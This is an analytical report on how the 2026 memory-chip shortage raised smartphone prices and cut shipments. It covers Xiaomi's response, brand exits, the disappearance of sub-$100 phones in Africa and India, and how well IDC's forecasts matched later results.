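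On the November earnings call, Lu called the third quarter perhaps the hardest for the phone industry in his career. He said that Xiaomi could not "simply" raise prices and had to protect its margin by selling better products, 每经网 reported. Xiaomi has nevertheless raised the prices of existing Redmi phones, and its chief financial officer listed price increases among the company's responses. Lu also mentioned "reasonable price adjustments", according to ITBear's transcript of the call, *小米集团 Xiaomi Corporation 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). He seems to prefer charging more for new models to raising the prices of old ones.

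The new models are expensive by Xiaomi's standards. The 18 Fold, launched in September, starts at 10,999 yuan, and the 18 Pro at 5,999 yuan. Xiaomi's share of sales of phones priced at 6,000 yuan or more in China rose by 1.2 percentage points, but only to 4.4%. It has room to grow in that price range, but its competitors already have most of the buyers.

American export controls are another obstacle. The 18 Fold runs on the O3, a processor that Xiaomi designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules for having advanced chips made abroad. China Entrepreneur reports that existing O3 orders appear safe for now but that further orders and later chips will need approval. People in the industry told the magazine that licenses for phone chips were likely, though slow approval could delay production.

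Lu also said that Xiaomi had a "cushion" of memory bought at favorable prices. A stock of chips protects profits because a phone's production cost reflects what the company paid for its memory, not the current price. If a maker has three months of stock, its costs rise about three months after memory prices do. Phone brands held about that much in the third quarter, according to TrendForce.

Xiaomi's stock of cheaper memory delays the cost increase but does not prevent it, so part of the third quarter's rise in contract prices may not reach the company's accounts until the fourth. An average phone costs Xiaomi 1,349 yuan to produce. If memory makes up 40% of that, the share Counterpoint found for mid-range phones, replacing the old stock with memory that is 10% more expensive would add 54 yuan per phone, or 40% of the current gross profit per phone.

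Xiaomi's balance sheet is consistent with stockpiling. Its inventories grew from 81 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 108.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Phone memory probably does not explain all of the increase. On the same assumptions, the memory for a full quarter of Xiaomi's phones costs about 17 billion yuan, and the company would already have held some in December. The inventories also include cars, appliances and unsold phones, and Xiaomi had to prepare for China's November shopping festival.

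Lu expects memory prices to stay high through the second quarter of 2027 and DRAM prices to rise further, according to Yicai Global. He saw no clear sign that demand for memory was weakening and expected no large increase in supply soon. He also expects Xiaomi's average phone price to keep rising, Caixin reported in *小米三季度经调整净利润下滑近六成 预计明年存储成本仍承压* (2026). That would move the company further away from the cheap phones it grew by selling.

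### Oppo, Vivo, Honor, Transsion and Huawei

Oppo and Vivo are private companies and do not publish quarterly accounts as Xiaomi does, so outsiders can track their shipments but not their margins. Oppo shipped 102 million phones in 2025, and IDC's totals imply about 104 million for Vivo. They do not have Xiaomi's car losses, but they also report no advertising business on Xiaomi's scale to offset a weak year in phones.

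Transsion was already struggling before the worst price increases. In January 2026 it told investors that its 2025 net profit had fallen by about half, partly because of memory prices. Because its customers buy the cheapest phones, it has fewer expensive models to move to and would find Xiaomi's response harder to copy.

Honor and Transsion, which each ship tens of millions of phones a year, were outside IDC's top five in 2025. The 400 million phones that IDC counted for makers outside the top five therefore came from large international companies as well as the small ones it expected to leave the market.

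China's market held up better at first than others. *卢伟冰直言手机最难一季，小米三季报承压投资未来* (2026), an article in The Beijing News, reports IDC figures showing that shipments fell by about 4% in the first half of 2026 and then by 15.2% in the third quarter, to 58.1 million. IDC wrote that higher prices and reduced specifications had begun to hold back demand, and that Android makers and small brands were under the most pressure.

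Huawei's shipments in China rose 17.3% in the third quarter, and China Entrepreneur describes it as the only leading brand that grew there. If Huawei had about 15% of the market a year earlier, shipments by all other companies together fell by about 21%, so Xiaomi's 20.4% decline in China was close to the average for Huawei's competitors.

Huawei probably benefited from selling most of its phones in China and relying less than Xiaomi on cheap models abroad. Its wide folding phone, the Pura X, on sale since March 2025, probably helped too. IDC found that the brands first to sell wide folding phones did better than those with only conventional designs. Huawei's growth shows that a Chinese maker could gain customers during the shortage, but not that its costs were unaffected, because a company can increase shipments by accepting a lower margin.

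### Which brands left the market

IDC predicted in February that smaller phone makers would exit. Several well-known brands did stop making phones or leave important markets in 2026, but their circumstances differed.

| Brand | What happened | Kind of exit | Role of memory costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meizu | Stopped developing its own new phones in China in February | Pause | Substantial, but the brand was already weak |
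| Realme | Left China in July | Regional withdrawal after a merger into Oppo | Probably secondary to overlap |
| OnePlus | Left the US and Europe in July | Regional withdrawal by an Oppo brand | Probably secondary to low sales and overlap |
| Black Shark | Released its last major phone series in 2022 | Business failure before the shortage | Little or none |
| Asus | Said in January that it would add no new phones | Pause | Probably small |

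Higher memory costs can push a weak brand out of the market because designing a phone costs about the same whether it sells well or badly. Suppose a model costs 100 million yuan to develop. At a gross profit of 118 yuan per phone, the maker has to sell about 850,000 phones to recover that cost. If more expensive memory cuts the profit to 60 yuan, it has to sell almost 1.7 million while higher prices are driving buyers away. A small brand probably cannot sell that many, though a large one may.

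Meizu fits this explanation best. In January 2026 it cancelled the Meizu 22 Air, and an executive blamed memory prices. A month later it paused its own development of new phone hardware in China and said it would look for outside partners. The company did not go bankrupt, and it kept its software business, which also supplies cars made by its parent group, Geely.

Meizu had been shrinking for most of a decade. It sold around 20 million phones a year in the mid-2010s, then lost most of its customers to larger Chinese rivals. In February 2024, when memory was still plentiful, it announced that it would stop developing traditional smartphones and concentrate on AI, although it later released more phones. The shortage explains the timing of Meizu's 2026 decision better than why the company was so vulnerable.

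Realme and OnePlus belong to Oppo, so their withdrawals did not remove an independent maker. Realme began as an Oppo brand in 2018, soon became a separate company, and returned to Oppo in January 2026. In China, it and OnePlus competed for largely the same buyers of fast, moderately priced phones online. After the merger, Oppo was paying for two phone ranges that took sales from each other.

Expensive memory makes that duplication harder to afford and gives a company reason to concentrate its supply on the models that earn the most. But Oppo would have had reason to combine the brands even if memory were cheap. Realme also sold most of its phones outside China, so the Chinese market it gave up mattered less to it than to its parent.

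OnePlus's problems in the West began before the memory shortage. It combined much of its business with Oppo in 2021, and in 2022 it stopped selling phones in Germany during a patent dispute with Nokia, which the companies settled in 2024. In the US, where most people buy phones through mobile operators, it remained a small brand beside Apple and Samsung. Memory costs made an already small business in distant markets less attractive.

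The decline of Black Shark, a gaming phone maker backed by Xiaomi, should not be blamed on the shortage. A planned sale to the Chinese internet company Tencent fell through in 2022, and Black Shark then cut many jobs. Its last major phone series, the Black Shark 5, came out that year, more than three years before memory prices jumped.

The Taiwanese computer maker Asus had also been retreating from phones for years. It took a large loss on its phone business in 2018 and narrowed its range to phones for gamers and enthusiasts. In January 2026, its chairman, Jonney Shih, said it would add no new models. He wanted to move resources to AI products such as robots and smart glasses. Asus continued to support the phones it had sold. High memory prices may have made the decision easier, but Asus's phones were expensive enough to absorb more of the increase than budget models could.

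These cases only weakly support IDC's reasoning, which was about makers of cheap phones. OnePlus and Asus sold mainly mid-priced and expensive phones, and Realme continued elsewhere under a large parent company. The closure of a budget maker that was profitable and growing before late 2025 would be stronger evidence. Small brands that sell in one or two countries are the most likely to close this way, but they are also the least likely to announce it.

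Xiaomi's "exit" was of the milder kind, in which a company drops its cheapest models and keeps selling the others. It gave up far more phone sales in a single quarter than Meizu, Black Shark and Asus made in a year.

Mergers can also look like growth in the market data. If a research firm counted Realme separately before 2026 and then combines it with Oppo, Realme's phones move from the smaller makers' total to Oppo's, and Oppo's market share rises without any additional sales. Later figures are comparable with Oppo's 102 million phones in 2025 only if that total also includes Realme.

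## The cheapest phones and the countries that depend on them

In February, Popal and Jeronimo called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical." They put 2025 shipments of these phones at about 171 million and expected memory to stay more expensive than before even after the shortage ended. Phone makers can save only a limited amount by fitting a smaller memory chip, because Tom's Hardware reports that the chips have a minimum cost. That minimum takes up much of the budget of a phone that sells for $60 or $80.

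IDC's language became stronger during the year. In May, it wrote that the segment would stay unviable even after the shortage stabilized in 2028. In August, it wrote, "The cheap smartphone era is not pausing. It is over."

### How far shipments have fallen

Shipments of phones under $100 fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC expected them to fall even faster in the second half. Makers shipped an average of about 43 million of these phones a quarter in 2025, so they probably still shipped about 17 million in the second quarter of 2026. Some of those phones may have contained memory that makers bought before the steepest price increases.

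Counterpoint forecasts a much smaller drop of 36% for phones under $99 in 2026, according to Baburajan. Even if shipments had held steady in the first quarter, a 60% drop in each of the other three would cut the year's total by 45%. Part of the difference may come from how Counterpoint sorts phones. If it uses wholesale prices, as in its cost estimates, a phone that now costs $110 in a shop could still count as under $99.

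Omdia expects shipments of phones under $400 to fall by more than 22% in 2026, shipments of more expensive phones to grow 5.7%, and the whole market to shrink 12%. These figures imply that phones under $400 made up about 64% of the market in 2025, and that shipments of more expensive phones will rise by about one for every seven cheaper phones lost.

IDC forecast in December that shipments of phones under $200 would fall by two thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Even if every phone under $100 disappeared, shipments of phones between $100 and $200 would also have to halve, from about 360 million to 180 million, for the total to fall that far.

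IDC's August forecast for 2027 included 285 million phones under $200. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, gives this figure for 2026, but 快科技 and Baburajan both give it as the earlier forecast for 2027. IDC therefore cut 105 million of these phones from its forecast but only 72 million phones from the total, so it must have added about 33 million phones at $200 or more.

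### Why Africa is more exposed than India

Phones under $150 made up nearly 60% of shipments in Africa in 2025 and about 30% in India, according to IDC. Worldwide, more than 360 million such phones shipped, about 29% of the total.

If the other phones in a region sell as before, its market shrinks by

share of cheap phones × fall in cheap phones

Losing half of all phones under $150 would shrink Africa's market by 30% and India's by 15%. India's total loss would also depend on how many of its phones cost between $150 and $200, a range where IDC also expects heavy losses. North America depends little on cheap phones, since 60% of the phones shipped there in the first quarter of 2026 cost more than $800.

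IDC's regional forecasts follow this pattern. The table uses the latest regional figures for each year, and those for 2027 come from GeekRadar and 快科技. India is included in Asia Pacific.

| Region | 2026, February forecast | 2026, May forecast | 2027, December forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and Africa | −20.6% | −23% | −20.1% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | – | −19% | – |
| Asia Pacific without Japan and China | −13.1% | −14% | – |
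| China | −10.5% | −13% | −16.2% |
| North America | – | −6.3% | – |
| Western Europe | – | – | −4.5% |
| World | −12.9% | −13.9% | −12.6% |

If the May forecast for 2026 and the December forecast for 2027 both hold, the Middle East and Africa will receive 38% fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025, compared with 25% fewer worldwide. IDC attributes Western Europe's smaller decline to its larger share of expensive phones and to financing by mobile operators.

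Smartphone shipments to the Middle East and Africa fell 10% in the second quarter of 2026 and 25% in the third, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Gibson (2026) in *MEA smartphone market in deepest-ever decline*. Shipments to Latin America fell 24% in the third quarter, which Shabeer (2026), in *Latin America Smartphone Market Falls 24% as Rising Prices Reshape Consumer Demand*, attributes to weaker household spending as well as memory shortages and higher prices. Both regions' third-quarter declines were only slightly larger than the worldwide decline of 20%.

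The third-quarter figure for the Middle East and Africa slightly exaggerates the decline, because Realme had sent many extra phones to the region in the second quarter and fewer to India and China. Its shipments to the region then fell 85%. The average decline over the two quarters is about 17% to 18%.

If Counterpoint's numbers are right, shipments in the first and fourth quarters would have to fall by an average of about 24% to match IDC's February forecast for the region, and by almost 29% to match its May forecast. A steep fall in the fourth quarter is plausible, partly because shipments were strong in the same quarter of 2025. Omdia found that African shipments rose 14% in that quarter and expected them to fall 22% in 2026, Developing Telecoms reported.

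African and Middle Eastern buyers also have fewer brands to choose from. Small brands' shipments to the region fell 45% in the third quarter, while Samsung's fell only 5% and Apple's 3%. The two companies' combined share rose from 33% to 43%. Ahmad Shehab, a Counterpoint analyst, said small makers could not get enough memory at a price low enough for entry-level phones. Samsung could keep supplying its cheaper Galaxy A series.

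Unlike buyers in most other countries, those in China could turn to Huawei, which brought its HarmonyOS operating system to entry-level phones and held or cut the prices of new models. IDC reported in May that this worked particularly well in smaller cities, where Android phones had become harder to afford.

### What buyers do instead

In February, IDC expected people who could not afford a new phone to keep their old one longer, buy a used one or, in some countries, go back to a feature phone (a basic handset with few apps).

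Francisco Jeronimo said in IDC's October results that many buyers were keeping their phones longer. Sales to Chinese consumers during the Double 11 shopping festival in November were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to 快科技. This drop in sales is better evidence of weak demand than a fall in shipments, because shipments can also fall when makers have too few phones to send. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* (2026) predicted that replacement cycles would remain altered through the end of the decade.

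If shipments settled 25% below their 2025 level and the number of smartphone users stayed the same, the average phone would have to stay in use a third longer (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). For example, a phone that used to last three years, including any time with a second owner, would have to last four.

Sales of used phones are growing, but probably not enough to make up for the fall in new phone shipments. Counterpoint Research's *2026 smartphone shipments to post worst annual decline on record* forecast that the used and refurbished market would grow 13% in 2026. IDC expects makers to ship about 177 million fewer new phones that year. For 13% growth to replace all of them, used phone sales would have to have reached about 1.36 billion in 2025, more than the number of new phones shipped.

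The supply of used phones also depends on people replacing phones that still work. If owners in richer countries wait longer to upgrade, fewer of their old phones reach buyers elsewhere. The used phones that do reach those buyers may weaken a later recovery in new phone sales. According to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026), someone who has already bought a refurbished phone may not need a new one when cheap models return.

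Paying by instalment spreads the cost of a phone without reducing it, and a lender must accept the risk that the buyer stops paying. Interest-free plans are less common outside developed markets, so the buyers who most need to spread the cost are less likely to get them. IDC gives no figures for the use of these plans in Africa or India.

A return to feature phones remains a prediction. IDC thought it could happen in some emerging markets as smartphones under $50 "cease to exist", but gave no shipment data to support it. Its forecast updates in May and August did not mention feature phones.

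### What it means for internet access

For many people in poorer countries, a cheap smartphone is the main way to get online. The mobile operators' association GSMA warned in September that the world could divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots" unless smartphones became affordable for billions more people. In its annual report on mobile internet, GSMA identifies the cost of handsets as the biggest barrier to getting online, according to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026).

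ITWeb reports that 3.4 billion people live within range of a mobile broadband network but do not use mobile internet. That number seems to include everyone offline, even those without coverage. ITWeb also reports that more than 90% of offline people have coverage, which would be about 3.1 billion, the estimate that Developing Telecoms attributes to GSMA.

Nearly 1 billion of the people who are offline live in Africa, according to WeeTracker's *Mobile Coverage Reaches 91% Of Africans Yet 1 Billion Remain Offline* (2026). South Asia also has many people offline. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) found that more than two thirds of those women live there or in sub-Saharan Africa. It also counts 595 million men offline in low- and middle-income countries. Together, these women and men total only 1.4 billion, probably because the global total also includes children,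 many of whom would not have their own phone at any price.

The gap between mobile internet coverage and use in Africa was already widening before the memory shortage. Between 2015 and 2024, when cheap phones were plentiful, the share of Africans who had coverage but did not use mobile internet rose by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Networks expanded faster than people bought smartphones, and only 24% of Africans owned one in 2024.

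Higher prices make it harder to catch up. GSMA's research arm considers a phone affordable if it costs no more than 15% to 20% of monthly GDP per person. In 2024, the median entry-level smartphone in low- and middle-income countries cost $54, or just under 16%, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. At the same income, the $30 increase Counterpoint expected for low-end phones would raise the share to about 25%, and a $100 phone would take almost 30%. The share would be higher for the many people who earn much less than the average.

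None of these figures shows that people have gone offline because of the shortage. Most describe 2024 or 2025, before the largest price increases reached shops. A fall in shipments doesn't directly reduce the number of internet users, since people can keep using the phones they have. The first effect is likely to be slower growth in that number, because people buying their first smartphone have no old one to keep using.

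### What would bring back the $100 phone

Suppose a phone sold for $90 in 2025. It contained $20 of memory and $40 of other parts, and the remaining $30 covered assembly, shipping, tax and the maker's and shop's margins. IDC's October figure implies that memory costs 4.5 times as much as before, which raises the phone's memory cost to $90. If everything else stays the same, the phone now has to sell for $160.

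For the phone to sell for $100, its memory can cost at most $30, or 1.5 times what it cost in 2025. Memory prices would have to fall by two thirds from their late-2026 level. If they began falling in mid-2027 at 10% a quarter, that would take more than two and a half years, and the $100 phone would return around the start of 2030.

A cheaper design would bring the phone back sooner. If halving its memory cut the memory cost by 40%, memory prices would have to fall by only 44%. Working memory is hard to cut, though, because budget phones are already moving to 4 GB. Storage is easier to cut. The Samsung Galaxy A08, an entry-level phone announced for India, has 64 GB of storage and a memory card slot, according to GeekRadar. A card can hold photos and downloads but cannot replace working memory, and the buyer must buy it separately.

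TrendForce said on December 3 that LPDDR4X and NAND flash might become cheaper earlier in 2027 than expected, partly because phone makers were cutting production, GeekRadar reported. In August, IDC had forecast that memory prices would keep rising until at least 2028. Both forecasts could be right if older phone memory gets cheaper while newer kinds get more expensive.

South Korea's government, Samsung and SK Hynix have announced a 10-year, $870 billion investment plan that aims to double the country's memory output within five years, according to Tom's Hardware. IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first, Gangwar reports. But memory makers have built too much before, and prices collapsed as recently as 2022 and 2023. IDC's model shows no return to 2025 prices within its forecast period, which suggests that prices will stay higher for several years, but not necessarily permanently.

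Counterpoint Research comes closest to predicting that cheap phones will return. Its *Global Smartphone Market to Fall 14% in 2026* (2026) expected shipments to move back toward their 2024 and 2025 levels by the end of the decade. IDC forecasts 773 million phones at $200 or more in 2027, so a return to about 1.26 billion would require almost 490 million phones on top of those. That would probably take a large recovery in phones under $200, though not necessarily in those under $100.

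That forecast is from August, and Counterpoint has since raised its expected decline for 2027 from 1.4% to 6%. Its analyst Yang Wang expected affordability to recover more slowly than supply, because shops first have to sell the phones that makers built with expensive memory. Even then, manufacturers have to decide that new cheap models are worth making.

GSMA is trying to lower phone prices without waiting for cheaper memory. In March it signed an agreement with six large African mobile operators and several phone makers to test 4G smartphones costing about $40 in six countries in 2026. GSMA's *Pioneering affordable access in Africa* acknowledges that memory prices make its target of $30 to $40 harder to reach. Operators could sell these phones at a loss and recover the money from data plans, but making the phones would still be unprofitable.

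## How IDC's forecast compares with what happened

IDC lowered its forecast for 2026 shipments in February, May and August, then raised it slightly on December 2. Over the same months, it kept raising its price forecast and predicting a later end to the shortage.

| IDC forecast | 2026 shipments | 2026 average price | 2027 shipments | When IDC expected relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – | – | – |
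| December 2025, moderate scenario | −2.9% | up 3–5% | – | possibly well into 2027 |
| December 2025, pessimistic scenario | −5.2% | up 6–8% | – | possibly well into 2027 |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +1.9% | mid-2027 |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% | 2028 |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% (calculated) | 2028 |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | $586 | −12.6% | second half of 2028 |

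The December forecast for 2027 is 953 million phones, which Baburajan reports is 72 million below the August forecast. The August figure was therefore about 1,025 million, 3% less than the 1,055 million that IDC then expected for 2026.

The largest change to the 2026 shipment forecast came between November and February. IDC had already taken memory prices into account in November, and on December 18 it kept that forecast and added the two scenarios as warnings. Ten weeks later, it officially forecast a decline more than twice as large as the one in the pessimistic scenario and acknowledged that the outlook was "more negative than even our most pessimistic scenarios". Memory prices probably explain much of the forecast error, since DRAM contract prices rose more than twice as fast in late 2025 as TrendForce had expected in October.

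The scenarios also understated how uncertain the outlook was. They were 2.3 percentage points apart, and the result for 2026 will probably be about nine points below the worse one.

### Shipments quarter by quarter

Shipments fell 4.1% in the first quarter of 2026, ending ten consecutive quarters of growth (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026, *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline*). They fell 6.7% in the second quarter and 22% in the third, to 255.3 million phones, the steepest year-on-year drop IDC has recorded for any quarter.

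The figures below are approximate and come from IDC's growth rates and annual totals. The last quarter is not over, so its row shows the figure needed for the December forecast to be correct.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 302 million | 289.7 million | −4.1% |
| April–June | about 300 million | about 280 million | −6.7% |
| July–September | 327 million | 255.3 million | −22.0% |
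| October–December | about 337 million | about 265 million (forecast) | about −21% |

Shipments in the first nine months were about 11% lower than a year earlier. If they fall 10% in the last quarter, full-year shipments will be down 11%, and if they fall 30%, full-year shipments will be down 16%. IDC's February forecast of a 12.9% fall for the year would be right if fourth-quarter shipments fell about 17%.

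IDC expected the drop to come sooner than it did. In February, with the first quarter nearly two thirds over, it forecast a 6.8% decline for that quarter and missed by about 8 million phones. It also expected shipments to "fall off dramatically beginning in the second quarter", but the steep fall came a quarter later than that, probably because makers still had memory and finished phones from before the largest price increases.

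### Why the December forecast is milder for 2026 but worse for 2027

In August, IDC expected shipments to fall 27.2% in the second half of 2026. They fell 22% in the third quarter, so they would have had to fall about 32% in the fourth to match that forecast. IDC's December forecast implies a fourth-quarter fall of about 21%. The revision adds roughly 35 million phones to the forecast total for 2026.

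In August, IDC expected Android shipments to fall 24.3%, but in December it expected them to fall 21.4%, according to Gangwar. The smaller decline accounts for about 29 million of the 35 million phones, and iPhones account for most of the rest.

One likely reason is early production. Kiranjeet Kaur, who studies devices at IDC, said in October that some makers had raised their production plans despite slow sales, because they expected parts to become scarcer in 2027. Kaur warned that unsold phones could build up if demand stayed weak. Early shipments would raise one year's total and lower the next year's, as in late 2025.

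If all 35 million phones were moved forward from 2027, they account for about half of the 72 million that IDC cut from its 2027 forecast, and the other 37 million reflect a weaker outlook.

| Million phones | 2026 | 2027 | Change in 2027 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | 1,055 | 1,025 | −3% | 2,080 |
| December forecast | 1,090 | 953 | −12.6% | 2,043 |
| December forecast without the shift | 1,055 | 988 | −6% | 2,043 |

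IDC's forecast for combined shipments in 2026 and 2027 fell by less than 2%. The drop forecast for 2027 looks much worse partly because early shipments raise the 2026 total and lower the 2027 total. The table shows the largest effect this timing could have. The actual effect may be smaller, because IDC may have been too pessimistic in August about how many phones people would buy in late 2026.

Some makers are already responding to weak demand. Samsung is cutting production because its expensive models have piled up unsold, and Xiaomi is reducing its fourth-quarter production to protect its profits, according to TrendForce research that Baburajan cites. If enough makers do the same, fourth-quarter shipments could fall further than IDC expected in December.

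### How other firms' figures compare

Counterpoint and Omdia also found a fall of about a fifth in the third quarter. All three firms expect a double-digit decline for the year, but their forecasts beyond that differ more.

| | July–September 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | −22% | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% |
| Counterpoint | −19% | −14% | −6% | +6% |
| Omdia | −20% | −12% | – | – |

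Baburajan reports Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 as a 15% decline, but the 14% in the table matches GeekRadar's calculation, in which Counterpoint's rates imply 81 phones in 2027 for every 100 in 2025, and 86 in 2028. IDC's forecasts imply 75 in 2027 and 78 in 2028. The two firms' forecasts for 2028 differ by about 100 million phones.

IDC's and Counterpoint's forecasts probably differ mainly because Counterpoint expects memory prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, about a year before IDC expects meaningful relief. If phone memory is still getting more expensive in late 2027, IDC's lower figures will look more likely.

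Omdia's forecast of a 12% decline in shipments for 2026 now looks too mild. Given IDC's count for the first nine months, it would be right only if shipments fell by just 14% in the fourth quarter, after falling by 20% or more in the third.

TrendForce tracks production, which can differ from shipments in a given quarter because a phone may leave the assembly line in September and the maker's warehouse in October. When makers build phones ahead of a parts shortage, production falls less than shipments, and shipments fall less than sales to buyers. Three firms using these different measures could therefore report different declines for the same quarter and all be correct.

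Firms that measure shipments still have to estimate them, and a percentage change combines the errors in two estimates. IDC's 22% fall is from 327.3 million phones in 2025 to 255.3 million in 2026. A firm that counted 2% more phones than IDC in 2026 and 2% fewer in 2025 would report a 19% fall, as Counterpoint did. Differences of 2% are plausible because several large makers don't publish shipment numbers.

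Early results also change as more data arrives. IDC published its worldwide figure on October 14, almost six weeks before Xiaomi reported its own shipments. For China, IDC first counted about 57.9 million phones in the third quarter, a fall of 15.4%, and later revised this to 58.1 million, a fall of 15.2%. It has made a larger revision to its total for all of 2025, which it has raised by about 7 million phones since January.

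### Whether Apple and Samsung gained share

Apple and Samsung gained market share, as IDC had predicted. Both shipped more phones in the first quarter than a year earlier while the market shrank. IDC reported that their shares rose again in the third quarter as declines at Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo deepened.

Counterpoint's third-quarter data allows a rough estimate of how much market share Apple and Samsung gained. Apple's revenue rose 17% and its average price 19%, so it shipped about 2% fewer phones (1.17 ÷ 1.19 = 0.98). The same calculation for Samsung gives a fall of about 6%. Total shipments fell 19%, so Apple's share of shipments was about 21% larger than a year earlier and Samsung's about 16% larger. If Samsung started from its 2025 average of 19%, its share rose to about 22%.

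Annual figures are more useful for Apple because new iPhones go on sale in September and raise sales in the last months of the year. The table uses IDC's forecasts by operating system. iOS runs only on iPhones, and HarmonyOS NEXT is Huawei's system.

| Share of worldwide shipments (calculated) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 79% | 72% | 69% |
| iOS | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| HarmonyOS NEXT | about 1% | 5% | 5% |

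Apple's share grows almost entirely because other companies ship fewer phones. IDC's December figures imply about 254 million iPhones in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025, while Android shipments fall by more than 210 million.

IDC still underestimated Apple for most of the year. Before May, it forecast that iPhone shipments would fall 8.1%. It changed the forecast to a 5.2% decline in May and a 1.3% decline in August. In May, IDC said Apple had secured memory early and was seeing strong demand for the iPhone 17, especially in China.

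Samsung's position is less certain. In May, IDC expected it to gain share because it had secured memory supply and had a stronger range of expensive and mid-priced phones. But the unsold stock that Samsung is now trying to reduce counted as shipments, so it may have inflated the company's earlier results. Samsung's share could fall in the fourth quarter even if it sells as many phones to buyers as before.

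### The February forecast, item by item

| | February forecast | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in 2026 | down | down in all three quarters reported |
| Shipments in 2026 | −12.9% | −14.0% (forecast) |
| Average price in 2026 | $523 | $586 (forecast) |
| Market revenue in 2026 | −0.5% | about +11% (calculated) |
| Winners | Apple and Samsung | both gained share |
| Shipments in 2027 | +1.9% | −12.6% (forecast) |
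| Relief | mid-2027 | second half of 2028 |

The direction of the change was fairly easy to predict by late February, when memory prices had already jumped and Counterpoint was about to publish almost the same forecast. The size was harder to predict, but IDC's current estimate for 2026 is within about 1% of the number of phones it forecast then. The February figure is also closer to the current estimate than the August figure is, although IDC had six more months of information in August.

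The price forecast was much less accurate. IDC expected the average price to rise by about $65 and now expects a rise of about $131, twice as much. If IDC is right that the fourth-quarter average will be $736, the average for the first nine months was about $538, so the record of $523 had probably been broken well before the holidays.

In February, IDC expected prices to rise 14% and shipments to fall 12.9%. It now expects prices to rise twice as much, with nearly the same fall in shipments. This is only weak evidence that buyers tolerated higher prices better than IDC assumed, because unsold stock and the loss of cheap models distort the numbers. If stocks are as high as Kaur feared, part of the drop in shipments expected from the larger price increase will come in 2027.

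IDC was right that size and buying power would help Apple and Samsung, the two largest makers, but it at first misjudged Huawei, which could gain customers in its home market by holding prices down. In December 2025, IDC listed Huawei with Xiaomi, Transsion and other makers whose thin margins would suffer. By May it had called Huawei's operating system a "bright spot" and raised its 2026 forecast for HarmonyOS phones from 42 million to 62 million. The latest figures imply about 52 million.

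IDC's February forecast implied about 1,119 million phones in 2027, 166 million more than IDC expects now. For 2028 the difference is about 200 million. China Daily quoted IDC's Nabila Popal as saying in February that the situation would not ease until "mid-2027, at least", so IDC had acknowledged that the shortage could last longer but did not include that in its numbers.

The length of the shortage mattered less for 2026 than IDC had suggested. Ryan Reith, who runs IDC's device research, said the shortage's length would "ultimately determine the extent of the market contraction", according to BizTechReports (2026). IDC has since pushed back the date when it expects the shortage to ease by about a year, but has changed its 2026 forecast by only one percentage point. A longer shortage mostly affects later years, because makers plan each year's phones and reserve memory for them in advance.

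### How far to trust these forecasts

IDC raised its forecast for the 2026 average price four times in a row, counting from the December scenarios, and lowered its forecast for 2027 shipments three times in a row. These runs should have been a warning, because a forecaster who uses all the available information has already included anything predictable and should be about as likely to revise a number up as down. If each revision were a coin toss, the chance of four increases in a row would be 1 in 16. The runs are short, and one shock drove both, but they suggest that IDC adjusted too slowly as memory prices rose.

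IDC does not publish its forecasting model, so outsiders cannot tell where it went wrong. An error in the price forecast could have come from IDC's assumptions about memory costs, how much of those costs phone makers would pass on, or how many cheap phones they would drop. IDC's estimates of past shipments are easier to check, at least for companies such as Xiaomi that publish their own shipment figures.

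IDC also sells its research to the industry it measures. According to its staff biographies, Popal manages client relationships and carries out custom projects, and Reith regularly talks with phone makers, suppliers, distributors and investors. These contacts give IDC information that outsiders lack, but also reasons to avoid offending the companies that supply its data and buy its reports.

It is unclear which way this would push the forecast. A phone maker might welcome an independent firm telling customers that higher prices are unavoidable, but not telling investors that the market will shrink by a quarter. The interests of IDC and phone makers overlap most clearly in IDC's advice to consumers. Kaur recommended holiday offers to people who could not put off buying a phone, since waiting was unlikely to bring lower prices. That advice is sensible if the forecast is right, and it also helps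 makers sell their stock. IDC underestimated the price increase until at least August, and nothing in the results so far suggests exaggeration.

A forecast can also affect shipments, because makers who expect less memory in 2027 have a reason to build phones now, just as they rushed phones out in late 2025. Phones shipped in 2025 instead of 2026 lower the 2026 total, and phones shipped in 2026 instead of 2027 raise it. If the amounts were similar, these effects roughly cancel out, but the 2025 and 2027 figures are still poor measures of what people bought in those years.

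IDC and Counterpoint both forecast about 14% for 2026, and their February forecasts were also close. But they rely on much of the same information, so they could both make the same mistake. Neither firm's February forecast for 2026 was far off, but that is only one year, and both firms started from the same shock.

### Whether the shortage could end early

One reason the shortage could end early is that it was small to begin with. If the buyers who have reserved about half of memory capacity needed 8% less than planned, they would free 4% of the total, enough to close the DRAM gap that GF Securities estimated in February. Prices could then fall as sharply as they rose.

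Phone memory prices were already rising more slowly by the third quarter, and some of them could fall in 2027, according to TrendForce's December outlook. If spending on AI data centers fell just as new factories opened, prices could drop quickly, as they did in 2022.

In *Think PC prices are bad now?*, Hunt (2026) reports that IDC's analysts do not expect personal computer sales to rebound even if AI demand weakens. The forecast is for computers, but phones depend on the same three memory makers.

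Long contracts are the strongest reason to expect a delay. Customers who have committed to buying memory may have to take it even if they need less. High-bandwidth memory already made for AI processors cannot go into a phone, so memory makers would first have to move wafers back to phone DRAM. After that, phone brands and shops would still have expensive stock to sell.

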